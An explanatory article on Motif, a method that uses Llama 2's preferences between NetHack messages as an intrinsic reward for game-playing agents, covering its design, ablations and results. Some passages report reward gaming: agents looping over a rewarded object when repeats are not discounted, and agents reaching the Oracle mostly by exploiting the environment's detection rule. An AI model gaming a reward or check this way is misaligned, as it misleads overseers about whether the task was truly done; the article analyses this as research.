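# Motif and its successors: language-model preferences as rewards for NetHack agents

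## NetHack as a test for learning agents before 2023

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) introduced Motif, a method for training game-playing programs on the preferences of a language model. They had the model compare pairs of short text messages from the video game NetHack, turned its answers into a numerical reward, and trained programs to maximize that reward. Two later methods, ONI and MaestroMotif, extend the idea. All three were tested on NetHack, and much of their design makes sense only in light of the game and how poorly earlier learning programs had played it.

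### The game and its learning environment

NetHack is a single-player dungeon exploration game from 1987. Letters and symbols on a text terminal represent walls, monsters and objects, and nothing happens until the player makes a move. To win, the hero must descend more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, climb out again, get through five exceptionally hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. The game generates its levels at random, so memorizing one dungeon doesn't help in the next. Death is permanent. A hero can die from starving, eating a rotten corpse or kicking a wall with too little health left, and the player then starts again at the top with a new hero. People often need years to win once, even with the help of the NetHack Wiki, and *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) described the full game as beyond the learning methods of the time.

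Much of NetHack's difficulty comes from how much a player must know. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) count over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster, and they use Medusa's Island to show how these interact. The hero must cross water to reach the island, and water rusts armor and blanks scrolls. Grease on a bag keeps its contents dry, and grease on armor stops a kraken from seizing the hero, but a cursed can of grease makes the hero drop their weapon. Medusa's gaze kills, so the hero also needs a mirror or a towel to use as a blindfold.

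The game reports many events in a line of text at the top of the screen, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Motif's language model reads only these messages. According to Klissarov and colleagues, a message appears on only about 10% to 20% of screens. The event it reports may be good for the player, bad or neutral, as when the hero walks into a wall and the game displays "It's solid stone."

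Küttler and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and four universities, built the NetHack Learning Environment, a programming interface to the game that leaves its rules unchanged. At each step, the environment passes a program the map as a grid of symbols, the hero's statistics, the inventory and the current message. The program then chooses one of 93 actions, the same ones a human player has. On a laptop, the environment ran about 14,400 steps per second, roughly sixteen times as fast as an Atari game in the same test. This speed matters because learning programs may need billions of steps. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of turns, roughly 10 to 100 times as many as a match of StarCraft or Dota 2. The programs that Küttler and colleagues trained to maximize the score lasted fewer than a thousand steps on average.

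### Rewards, and the tasks that supply them

These programs learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program that plays is called the agent, and the rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. After each action, the environment returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A reward a thousand steps away keeps about 37% of its value when γ = 0.999, but almost none when γ = 0.99.

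Klissarov and colleagues use the example of a locked door and a key to explain the central difficulty. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 the rest of the time. This reward is called sparse because it arrives so rarely. Unlike a person, an agent that starts from scratch doesn't know what keys are for, so it has no reason to pick one up. It has to stumble on the whole sequence (find the key, take it, carry it to the door, use it) before it receives any reward, and then it has to work out which of its many actions led to the reward.

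The reward of 1 for opening the door is extrinsic, meaning it comes from the environment. A common remedy for sparse rewards is to add an intrinsic reward, which comes from some other source, and train the agent on the weighted sum of the two. In this example, a small bonus for picking up keys would be enough. But someone has to know that keys deserve a bonus, and writing such bonuses by hand for everything in NetHack is impractical.

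The learning environment comes with several tasks, each a different extrinsic reward on the same game. The experiments with Motif use these:

- The score task pays the increase in NetHack's own score at every step. Early in a game the score comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching new dungeon levels, so the reward is fairly frequent.
- The staircase tasks pay once, when the agent enters dungeon level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the version. Klissarov and colleagues set the payment at 50. In the original task of 2020, the agent earned 100 for reaching the first staircase down and had 1,000 steps to do it.
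- The oracle task pays only when the agent stands next to the Oracle, a character whom the game places at random between levels five and nine. The payment was 1,000 in 2020 and 50 in the Motif experiments. The environment goes by what the screen displays next to the hero, which turned out to be a weakness.

Score is an imperfect measure of good play. Some experts win while deliberately keeping their score low, and Küttler and colleagues doubted that training on score would ever be enough to beat the game. They recommended it as a stopgap because their real standard, ten wins in a row with randomly chosen heroes, looked out of reach. The 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition between hand-written bots and trained agents, also measured its entrants by score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*).

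### Paying agents for novelty

Before language models, intrinsic reward was usually based on novelty, with the agent rewarded for reaching situations it had rarely seen. When there are few possible situations, a programmer can count visits to each one and give a reward of 1/n or 1/√n on the nth visit. In NetHack almost every screen is new, so a count of whole screens would rarely exceed one, and the agent needs an estimate of how familiar a screen is.

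*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, a method that estimates how unfamiliar an observation is with little computation. RND uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has met. Its squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², is the bonus. The error is small on familiar observations, because the predictor has trained on them or similar ones, and large on unfamiliar ones. The fixed target guards against a known problem in which an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what comes next keeps watching random noise, such as television static.

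RND did very well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards. The mean score was 8,152, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. On NetHack the results were more modest. Küttler and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps with and without RND, using four kinds of hero:

| Hero | Score, no bonus | Score, RND | Staircase found, no bonus | Staircase found, RND | Oracle found, no bonus | Oracle found, RND |
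|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 748 | 780 | 77% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Valkyrie | 573 | 647 | 75% | 91% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Wizard | 314 | 352 | 80% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Tourist | 11 | 219 | 50% | 57% | 0% | 0% |

Küttler and colleagues call the gains in score substantial, which seems generous for three of the four heroes, whose scores rose by between 4% and 13%. The tourist's score rose a lot, but the tourist without a bonus had barely left the first level. Only one valkyrie found the Oracle, by luck and without a bonus. Klissarov and colleagues later tried RND with a different agent, along with two newer novelty methods, NovelD and E3B. None of the three significantly improved on the extrinsic reward alone on the score task or made meaningful progress on the oracle task.

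One explanation, given by Küttler and colleagues, is that a bonus for new situations gives an agent little direction in NetHack. The dungeon changes every game and has hundreds of kinds of creature, so the agent meets new situations whatever it does. However, one of their own experiments suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Agents trained on the RND bonus alone made no significant progress through the dungeon even when the random seed, and so the dungeon, stayed the same from game to game.

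Burda and colleagues had already found that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch a particular object, but fails when decisions far apart in time must be coordinated. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six locked doors and four keys, and each key works once. To get through the last two doors, the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The RND agent did this only rarely and by accident. Finding the Oracle in NetHack takes at least as much patience, because the agent has to survive several levels, and often search them thoroughly, with no extrinsic reward along the way.

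### The standard agent

To compare rewards, researchers need to hold the agent constant. The Motif experiments use CDGPT5, short for Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which a developer with the username Miffyli released in 2022. CDGPT5 is a fairly small neural network that, despite its name, contains no language model. It has separate parts for the message, the hero's statistics and a cropped view of the map around the hero.

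CDGPT5 learns with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent plays with its current policy, then PPO estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected and makes the better ones more likely. PPO also limits each update so that one lucky stretch of play doesn't undo what the agent has learned. In the settings that Klissarov and colleagues used, the training objective stops improving once an action's probability has shifted by about 10%. Their software ran at about 20,000 frames per second on 20 processor cores and one graphics card. At that rate, a standard CDGPT5 run of a billion steps takes around 14 hours.

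### Rewards from people and from language models

By 2023 there were two ideas for getting a reward without programming it by hand. The older one was to learn it from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which showed better behavior. A neural network then learned to assign rewards so that the preferred clips got higher totals, and the agent trained on those rewards. The researchers chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks with 700 comparisons, and learned a fair amount on most of seven Atari games with 5,500.

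NetHack lacked a practical source of preference judgments. The contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that pace, the 500,000 comparisons Motif later used would take 400 to 700 hours of work by someone who also knew NetHack. Collecting all the comparisons in advance was also risky. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the learned reward captured just part of what mattered. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

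A newer approach used a language model to provide the reward. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 a description of a task, a description or a few examples of the behavior a user wanted, and a text account of what the agent had done. GPT-3 judged whether the behavior fit, and the agent received a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no. In a negotiation game, agents trained this way showed the requested style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

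That negotiation lasted at most 100 steps, and the other test games lasted one step. An account of a whole NetHack game would have been far too long for the language models of the time. Models that can read longer texts would ease that problem, but a single yes-or-no judgment after thousands of actions is about as sparse as the oracle task's own reward.

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, gave rewards during play instead. They wanted agents to explore more as people do, by trying keys on doors and climbing ladders. An agent that seeks only novelty might try every arrangement of the furniture in a house. Their method, ELLM, gives a language model a text description of the current situation and a list of available actions, and asks what to do next. The agent earns a reward if a caption of what it then does is close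 enough in meaning to one of the suggestions, and the reward is proportional to the similarity. Suggestions it has already carried out in the same episode earn nothing. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, about 65% of the suggestions were sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game.

Klissarov and colleagues list ELLM among methods that cannot use a language model's common sense for exploration. That seems unfair, since ELLM is designed to guide exploration. The practical objections to using it in NetHack are more convincing. ELLM queries the language model for suggestions at every step, which, if done literally, would require a billion queries in one CDGPT5 run. It also needs a program that can describe any situation in words. NetHack has no built-in program for this and only shows a short message on one screen in every five or ten.

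## How Motif turns preferences between game messages into a reward

Klissarov and colleagues released Motif in September 2023 and presented it at ICLR 2024. Motif avoids both practical problems that ELLM would have in NetHack, because its language model runs only before the agent starts training and reads only the messages that the game already displays.

The method has three phases. First, the language model, called the annotator, compares pairs of messages. A small neural network, the reward model, then learns from these comparisons to give each message a score. Finally, an agent trains on an intrinsic reward based on those scores, either alone or added to the extrinsic reward.

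Klissarov and colleagues built Motif on the idea that evaluating is often easier than generating. Anyone who knows a little about dungeon games can tell that the message "You find a hidden passage" is good news. Finding the passage is harder because the player has to read the map, decide where to search and press the right keys, all of which Motif leaves to reinforcement learning.

### Annotating pairs of messages

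Klissarov and colleagues collected the messages by training ten CDGPT5 agents on the score task, each with a different random seed, for a billion steps. They recorded 100 games per agent every 100 million steps, for a total of about 10,000 games and 10 million observations. The quality of play varied widely because some games were recorded when the agents had barely begun to learn and others when they had finished training.

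The dataset holds only what appeared on the screen, without the agents' actions or rewards. Klissarov and colleagues see this as an advantage because such data is often easy to get, for example from videos of people playing. But they got theirs by training agents on the score, which works only where agents already have a reward they can learn from. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), who introduced ONI in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, object that many environments have no such reward, and that this is the main reason for wanting an intrinsic one.

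From this dataset, Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 random pairs of observations and gave the annotator the two messages in each pair. They didn't remove duplicates, so common messages appeared in many comparisons. Only 5% to 10% of the pairs had identical messages. If 80% to 90% of screens have no message, at least 64% of random pairs should be two blanks, so the sample must have contained far more screens with text than ordinary play does.

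The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Klissarov and colleagues first tested whether it could describe NetHack. Its answer was correct about the Amulet of Yendor, the random dungeons and permanent death. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, misidentified the game as a first-person shooter.

The standing instructions describe the annotator as a helpful and honest judge of good play. This wording helped Llama 2 concentrate on the messages in front of it, whereas some other prompts led it to invent events. The default prompt then makes its requests in this order:

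1. Summarize what you know about NetHack, and mention the goal of the game.
2. Prefer agents that maximize the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.
3. Analyze what each message means, using only the message and your knowledge of the game.
4. Compare the two messages from first principles.
5. Declare which one is more likely to make progress toward the goal, by answering 1, 2 or "None".

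The prompt ends with the two messages. Its second request is the hint about good play, which the zero-knowledge prompt leaves out. Asking for the analysis before the verdict is a form of chain-of-thought prompting. A language model writes each piece of its answer based on the text so far, so the verdict can draw on the summary and analysis before it.

A short program searches the reply for the verdict. If it finds none, it continues the conversation with a prompt to choose the best message. If that fails too, it drops the pair. The annotator gave a usable answer about 90% of the time with most versions of the prompt. When the two messages are identical, the program records "None" without querying the annotator. Klissarov and colleagues set the randomness of Llama 2's replies very low (a sampling temperature of 0.1), so the same pair would usually get the same answer.

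In an example from Klissarov and colleagues' appendix, the annotator compared "It's solid stone." with a message reporting a staircase up and an orcish helm on the floor, and preferred the one about the staircase and the helm. It wrote that a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon and that the helm might help in combat, whereas the message about stone gives no information about monsters or treasure. The researchers present this as a clear case of the model anticipating progress. The choice is sensible, but part of the reasoning is wrong, because a staircase up leads back toward the surface.

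The appendix also gives a comparison between a blank message and "It's solid stone." The annotator again gave a sensible answer, "None", but it misread the message as meaning that the hero was standing on a stone floor, when the hero had walked into a wall. Motif keeps only the verdict, so neither misreading mattered here. Two examples are too few to tell how often a misreading changes the verdict, but it must sometimes happen among 500,000 pairs.

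Annotation took a lot of computing, though much less than querying the model during play would have. In the notes to their code, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 70B needs about 72 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics card) to annotate 100,000 pairs. At that rate, the full 500,000 pairs would take 360 GPU hours, or about two days on a machine with eight cards. They add that 100,000 pairs should be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results. The agents later played for two billion steps, and one query per step would have taken over 160 GPU years at the same speed.

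### Fitting a reward to the answers

The reward model takes a message *m* and returns a number *r*(*m*). It is a convolutional network that detects short patterns of characters anywhere in the text. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" share most of their characters, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other. It has to generalize because the 500,000 pairs cover at most a tenth of the recorded observations, and because later agents may encounter messages that aren't in the dataset.

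The annotator's answers are choices, not numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Motif uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the annotator prefers message *a* to message *b*:

P(*a* ≻ *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))]

This equals 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as *d* increases.

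Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which measures how badly these probabilities fit the annotator's answers. The loss for one pair depends on the answer:

- If the annotator prefers *a*, the loss is −ln P(*a* ≻ *b*).
- If it prefers *b*, the loss is −ln P(*b* ≻ *a*).
- If it answers "None", the loss is −ln √(P(*a* ≻ *b*) · P(*b* ≻ *a*)), which is the average of the other two.

Suppose the reward model currently gives "You find a hidden door." a reward of 1.2 and "You see here a tin." a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks the hidden door is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If the annotator picks the hidden door, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If it picks the tin, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. If it answers "None", the loss is the average of these two, 0.81.

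The slope of the loss determines how strongly each answer changes the rewards. With respect to the difference *d*, the slope is P(*a* ≻ *b*) − *t*, where *t* is 1 if the annotator prefers *a*, 0 if it prefers *b*, and 0.5 if it answers "None". In the example, an answer that agrees with the network's ranking gives a slope of size 0.27 and widens the gap between the rewards, while a preference for the tin gives a slope of size 0.73 and narrows it. "None" gives a slope of size 0.23 and also narrows the gap, until the rewards are equal. Zheng and colleagues note that "None" has the same effect as a label that gives each message an even chance of being preferred.

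Klissarov and colleagues allowed the annotator to answer "None" because this reduces the noise from mistaken choices and helps with normalizing the reward later. If the annotator had to choose between a blank message and "It's solid stone.", its choice would be nearly random, and the network would still learn from it. A "None" instead teaches the network that the two messages deserve about the same reward.

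They trained the network on 80% of the pairs and kept the other 20% to check its predictions. They stopped after ten passes through the data, around the point where the loss on the held-out pairs leveled off.

The learned rewards rank the messages, but their zero point and scale are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, and so the predicted preference probabilities too. The scale depends partly on how long training lasts, because if the annotator always prefers one message to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, however large it gets.

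### From the reward model to the playing agent

A reinforcement learning agent is sensitive to both the zero point and the scale of its reward. It could gain by making any message appear, good or bad, if every message were worth at least 5, and by avoiding messages or dying early if every message were worth −5. Klissarov and colleagues therefore normalize the reward before play by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues specify that both figures come from the annotated dataset. After normalization, an average message is worth 0, and a message one standard deviation above average is worth 1.

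Two further changes produce the intrinsic reward that the agent receives:

*r*ᵢₙₜ(*m*) = *r*(*m*) / *N*(*m*)³ if *r*(*m*) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

Here *r*(*m*) is the normalized reward, and *N*(*m*), the episodic count, is the number of times message *m* has appeared in the current game, including this time.

Klissarov and colleagues use the cut at the median to reduce noise from an imperfect annotator, and accept that it also discards some meaning. The main drawback is that the agent loses most of the information about bad events. The lowest-ranked messages include several that a person would also rank low, such as those about kicking a kitten or collapsing under a heavy load. After the cut, these bring no reward, the same as a dull message just below the median. If the median lies close to the mean, nearly all the remaining rewards are positive. Motif therefore rewards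 good events without punishing bad ones.

The episodic count limits how much an agent can earn by repeating itself. A message earns its full reward the first time it appears in a game, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. The total is the first reward multiplied by 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, a sum that never exceeds 1.202. However often the agent brings up the same message, all the repeats together add only about 20% to what it earned the first time. Smaller exponents are less strict. This table shows the total earned from one message, as a multiple of its first reward:

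| Exponent on the count | After 10 appearances | After 1,000 appearances | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no count) | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.645 |
| 3 (Motif) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.202 |

The count also limits the reward from the blank message, which appears on most screens. Even if the reward model ranked this message above the median, its reward on the tenth blank screen would be a thousandth of its reward on the first.

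Earlier novelty methods for NetHack also used episodic counts, but Klissarov and colleagues describe theirs as a way of normalizing the annotator's reward. The count does a little more than that, since an agent that earns almost nothing from repeated messages has a strong reason to seek variety. Unlike RND's bonus for a familiar observation, which fades over training, the count restarts in every game, so the first door an agent opens earns as much in its ten-thousandth game as in its first.

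The count goes by the exact text, so killing a newt and killing a gecko, which produce different messages, each earn their full reward once. Killing a second newt earns only an eighth as much as killing the first. The same applies to "You descend the stairs.", one of the highest-ranked messages. Reaching a third dungeon level is at least as much of an achievement as reaching a second, but if the game displays the same message both times, the second descent earns an eighth of the intrinsic reward of the first.

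The agent trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards:

total reward = α₁ · *r*ᵢₙₜ + α₂ · extrinsic reward

The intrinsic weight α₁ is 0.1 in all the main experiments. The extrinsic weight α₂ is 0.1 on the score task and 10 on the staircase and oracle tasks. For example, suppose the raw rewards in the dataset have a mean and median of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The hidden door's raw reward of 1.2 then normalizes to (1.2 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 1. Its message adds 0.1 to the total reward the first time it appears in a game and 0.0125 the second time. The tin's raw reward of 0.2 is below the median, so its message adds nothing.

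On the oracle task, the reward of 50 for finding the Oracle becomes 500 after weighting. That equals the intrinsic reward for seeing 5,000 different messages for the first time, each rated as highly as the one about the hidden door. But until an agent first receives the reward for finding the Oracle, it can learn only from the intrinsic reward.

Klissarov and colleagues also ran agents on the intrinsic reward alone by setting α₂ to 0. In those runs, the game continued after the agent reached the task's goal and ended only when the hero died. The learning environment had an eat command, but a flaw kept agents from eating most of what they carried, so Klissarov and colleagues added an action that eats a random item from the inventory.

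### Varying the count, the threshold and the weights

Klissarov and colleagues tested these choices on the score task by changing one at a time. Motif's score held up across a wide range of thresholds and count exponents, but the method failed when they set the exponent to 0, which gave every repeat the full reward.

They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the annotator's preferences and the actions available to the agent. Llama 2 ranks messages about objects such as weapons and armor highly, because picking up better equipment is a standard strategy in NetHack. One of the highest-ranked messages is "You see here a runed dagger." But the score task offers only some of the game's commands, and the ones for using such objects aren't among them. The agent therefore gets stuck in loops around objects it can't use. For example, it might step off the dagger and back onto it for the rest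 of the game. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward every second step is worth about 500 times a single reward, which is more than the agent could expect to gain by leaving to explore. With the count in place, the reward for seeing the dagger soon falls to almost nothing.

The missing commands are probably only part of the explanation. "The door opens." is also among the highest-ranked messages, and an agent with every command available could open and close the same door all game. If every repeat earns the full reward, the agent may keep repeating any easy event that produces a highly ranked message. This problem arises because the annotator judges messages without the agent's history, so it can't take into account that the agent has already seen the dagger 300 times.

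Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem with a different reward, so it isn't specific to Llama 2's preferences. They built a simplified version of ELLM that rewards the agent according to how closely the words of a message match a written goal. It did well on NetHack with an episodic count, but without one its success rate was zero on all three tasks where they compared the two versions.

Klissarov and colleagues kept the intrinsic weight at 0.1 and varied the weight on the extrinsic reward, which is the game score. The agent scored highest when the extrinsic weight was also around 0.1. As they raised it further, the score tended to fall, until it matched that of an agent trained on the extrinsic reward alone. Weighting the score more heavily made the agent worse at earning it because a large extrinsic weight makes the intrinsic reward negligible by comparison. The agent then loses the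 guidance that helped it play better than an agent trained only on the score.

These tests support using a count more firmly than they support the exact values chosen. They cover only the score task, where the extrinsic reward is fairly frequent. In the oracle task, the agent relies much more on the intrinsic reward, so the results could be more sensitive to the threshold or the exponent.

### Information that the reward ignores

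For simplicity, Klissarov and colleagues gave the reward model only the message as input. A message therefore has the same normalized reward in every situation, and only the count can change what the agent earns from it. One of the highest-ranked messages is a prompt offering the hero a partly eaten rothe corpse to eat (a rothe is a kind of monster). Accepting is useful if the hero is hungry and the kill is fresh, but it can be fatal if the corpse is old, and the message doesn't include the corpse's age. Llama 2's comparison of the blank message with "It's solid stone." also pointed to this problem, noting that the hero's surroundings, inventory and dungeon level would help in judging progress.

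A message's length can also mislead the annotator. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 was generally biased toward longer messages, which they thought might make the reward worse. NetHack often joins the reports of several events into one line, so a long message may only mean that a lot happened at once. The line "You hit the black naga hatchling! The black naga hatchling bites!" ranks near the top, even though its second half reports that the player was bitten.

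The annotator's input doesn't include the agent's actions, so a message earns the same reward whether the agent got it through skill or by accident. This simplifies annotation, because it doesn't require understanding the game's controls. PPO has to work out which actions led to a good message. That is much easier than working out which actions led to the Oracle, because messages arrive far more often.

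Lastly, the annotator isn't used once the agent starts training. The reward model is fixed by then, and nobody checks whether its rewards still make sense for what the agent has learned to do. Christiano and colleagues had already found this risky with human comparisons. Motif's dataset reduces the risk somewhat because it includes agents at ten stages of training, but all of those agents were learning from the score. An agent that plays differently, or gets deeper into the dungeon, may encounter messages that the annotator never compared, and the reward model can only score them by their similarity to messages it was trained on. ONI later addressed this by having the language model label messages from the agent's own games during training.

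## Gains over agents trained on the game score

To measure what Motif's reward adds, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the score task, the three staircase tasks and the oracle task. Each agent received one of four rewards: the extrinsic reward alone, the extrinsic reward plus RND's novelty bonus, Motif's intrinsic reward alone, or a weighted sum of Motif's reward and the extrinsic reward. Each result is an average over ten agents with different random seeds, reported with the standard deviation.

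### The score task

Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward ended with higher scores than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both rewards learned faster and finished well ahead of the rest. RND's bonus made little difference. As far as Klissarov and colleagues know, no earlier deep reinforcement learning agent trained on an intrinsic reward alone had beaten one trained on the environment's own reward, at least in a complex task where that reward is fairly frequent.

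The Motif paper shows the scores as learning curves over two billion steps, not in a table, and the labels on the score axis stop at 1,000. It gives no exact figure for the gain, but according to its appendix, Motif sometimes doubles the performance of the agents that generated its dataset. Those agents trained for one billion steps and Motif's agents for two, so part of the difference may come from longer training. All of these agents were still playing the opening of NetHack. Zheng and colleagues, who later used most of the same tasks, place those tasks in the very earliest part of the game, where an agent sees only a small fraction of the possible messages.

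An agent trained on Motif's intrinsic reward can outscore one trained on the game score because PPO improves the current policy in small steps and doesn't find the best policy for a reward. It can settle on habits that earn points quickly but get the hero killed. Discounting makes this worse, because points earned thousands of steps later count for very little. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score rushed down the dungeon, while the intrinsic reward encouraged survival. The result shows that Motif's reward was easier for this agent to learn from than the score was, and a better learning algorithm might narrow the gap.

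A higher score also doesn't always mean better play. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a study of language-model agents, again uses the NetHack score as the training reward, but its main measure of success is estimated progress toward winning, based on games played by people.

### Baselines without a language model

Besides RND, Klissarov and colleagues tested two other novelty methods, NovelD and E3B. NovelD combines a bonus inspired by RND with episodic counts. E3B learns which features of the screen matter for predicting the agent's own actions, then gives a bonus when those features look new within the current game. None of the three methods significantly improved on the extrinsic reward in the score task. A badly chosen intrinsic weight is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tried six weights for each method, with the largest at least 10,000 times the smallest.

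A simpler baseline gives better evidence of the language model's contribution. Klissarov and colleagues removed the annotator and gave every message a reward of 1. If the rest of Motif stayed the same, the episodic count would turn this into a bonus for seeing new text. An agent would earn as much from its first "You collapse under your load." as from its first "You kill the newt!" They report that neither this baseline nor any of their others was competitive with Motif. The count alone therefore doesn't produce the gains, though it is essential to Motif.

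This comparison shows that it matters which messages earn a reward, but not that only a language model can choose them. Klissarov and colleagues didn't test rewards based on a short list of phrases written by a programmer, such as "You kill" and "gold pieces". A simple alternative may be quite strong, since Zheng and colleagues' simplified version of ELLM, which only compares words, later came close to Motif.

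Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model choose the actions itself. It made no progress, although they say that much more work on the prompt might have helped.

### The staircase and oracle tasks

On the easiest staircase task, which rewards reaching dungeon level 2, Motif's agents learned faster than the others, but RND's agents ended with a higher success rate. RND had already helped most kinds of hero find the first staircase in the 2020 experiments. Klissarov and colleagues don't explain why Motif ended lower. The intrinsic reward may have drawn its agents into fights that they sometimes lost before finding the stairs. The agents are unlikely to have put off the stairs to collect more intrinsic reward, because reaching the staircase earns thousands of times as much reward as a good new message.

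The results were much clearer on the tasks for levels 3 and 4. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never succeeded, with or without RND's bonus. Motif's agents made significant progress when trained on the intrinsic reward alone, and more when trained on both rewards. An agent on these tasks has to survive and explore at least two levels before it receives any reward from the environment, but Motif rewards it along the way for finding hidden doors, killing monsters and taking the stairs.

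Klissarov and colleagues are less clear about how the other baselines did on level 4. They write in the main text that NovelD and E3B brought no benefit over RND, whose agents never succeeded, but they write in the appendix that some baselines brought gains on level 4 when combined with the extrinsic reward. Both statements could be true if the gains came from the baseline that gives a reward of 1 for every message. In that case, part of Motif's advantage on this task would come from rewarding new messages of any kind, not from the annotator's preferences.

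On the oracle task, agents trained on both rewards reached a success rate of about 30%. Earlier methods had made meaningful progress on this task only by learning from human demonstrations. In the forum post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead researchers, reports that agents trained on either reward alone never found the Oracle. Agents seem to have needed the intrinsic reward to stay alive and active long enough to receive the extrinsic one, which then reinforced the actions that earned it. However, the 30% is a misleading measure of exploration, because the agents mostly earned the reward by exploiting how the environment detects the Oracle and almost never went past the first dungeon level.

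### How much the intrinsic reward owes to the score

Klissarov and colleagues report in their abstract that, surprisingly, an agent can beat a score-trained agent "by only learning to maximize its intrinsic reward". This is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the intrinsic reward is unrelated to the score, because information about the score could have reached it in two ways.

One is the dataset, since all its messages came from agents trained on the score. The dataset contains no scores, so the annotator couldn't have learned from it that killing a monster earns points. But training on the score affects which messages appear and how often. Agents pressing keys at random would rarely kill anything or find a staircase, and most of their messages would be about walls and closed doors. The reward model would then have had few examples of the events that matter most for the score.

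The other is the default prompt, where the connection is more direct. It includes a hint to prefer agents that maximize the score, and two of the hint's three examples, killing monsters and going down stairs, are the main sources of points early in a game. The prompt therefore described much of the scoring rule to the annotator. Agents trained with the zero-knowledge prompt, which omits this hint, still performed well but scored significantly lower.

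Zheng and colleagues object that Motif's dataset gives it privileged information, because the data come from earlier agents that had learned from the game score. This objection is strongest for the staircase and oracle tasks, where agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone had only a sparse reward to learn from, while Motif also benefited indirectly from the much more frequent score. Zheng and colleagues add that collecting the data takes a billion extra steps of play. The actual experiment used ten agents and therefore ten times as many steps, although all of Motif's experiments then shared the same data. The learning curves leave out these steps, so they make Motif look more efficient than the whole process was.

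### Removing games from the dataset

Klissarov and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to the concern about the dataset. They removed pairs of observations in two ways, based on the score of the game each observation came from. In one version, they dropped every pair with an observation from a game that scored above a maximum of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400. In the other, they removed both the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring games, which made the data less diverse. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs, and new agents on the score task with both rewards.

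A pair survives only if both of its observations do, so the number of pairs falls quickly. If half of the observations remain, only about a quarter of the pairs do. The table gives the approximate numbers for the second version, calculated from the percentiles, with the results that Klissarov and colleagues describe:

| Games kept, by score percentile | Observations kept | Pairs kept | Motif's performance |
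|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 500,000 | Full |
| 5th to 95th | 90% | 405,000 | At most a minimal drop |
| 15th to 85th | 70% | 245,000 | At most a minimal drop |
| 25th to 75th | 50% | 125,000 | At most a minimal drop |
| 35th to 65th | 30% | 45,000 | Collapse |

The results with a maximum score were similar. Performance held up with a maximum of 700, which left around 100,000 pairs, and collapsed with a maximum of 400, which left a few tens of thousands.

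Motif therefore doesn't need messages from the best games. This makes sense because the annotator judges events, not whole games, and a hero who dies early can open doors and kill newts first. The result also makes it unlikely that Motif works by copying the best players in its dataset. Klissarov and colleagues considered adding a baseline that imitates the play in the dataset, but left it out because such a method typically doesn't outperform the agents it learns from.

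The collapse is harder to interpret because each cut changed both the content and the size of the dataset. The agents may have failed because the remaining games were too similar or too poor, or because there were too few pairs to train a good reward model. Training on 45,000 pairs drawn at random from the full dataset would have helped to separate these explanations, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report such a test. The number of pairs is a plausible cause because the dataset was a similar size at the point of collapse in both versions.

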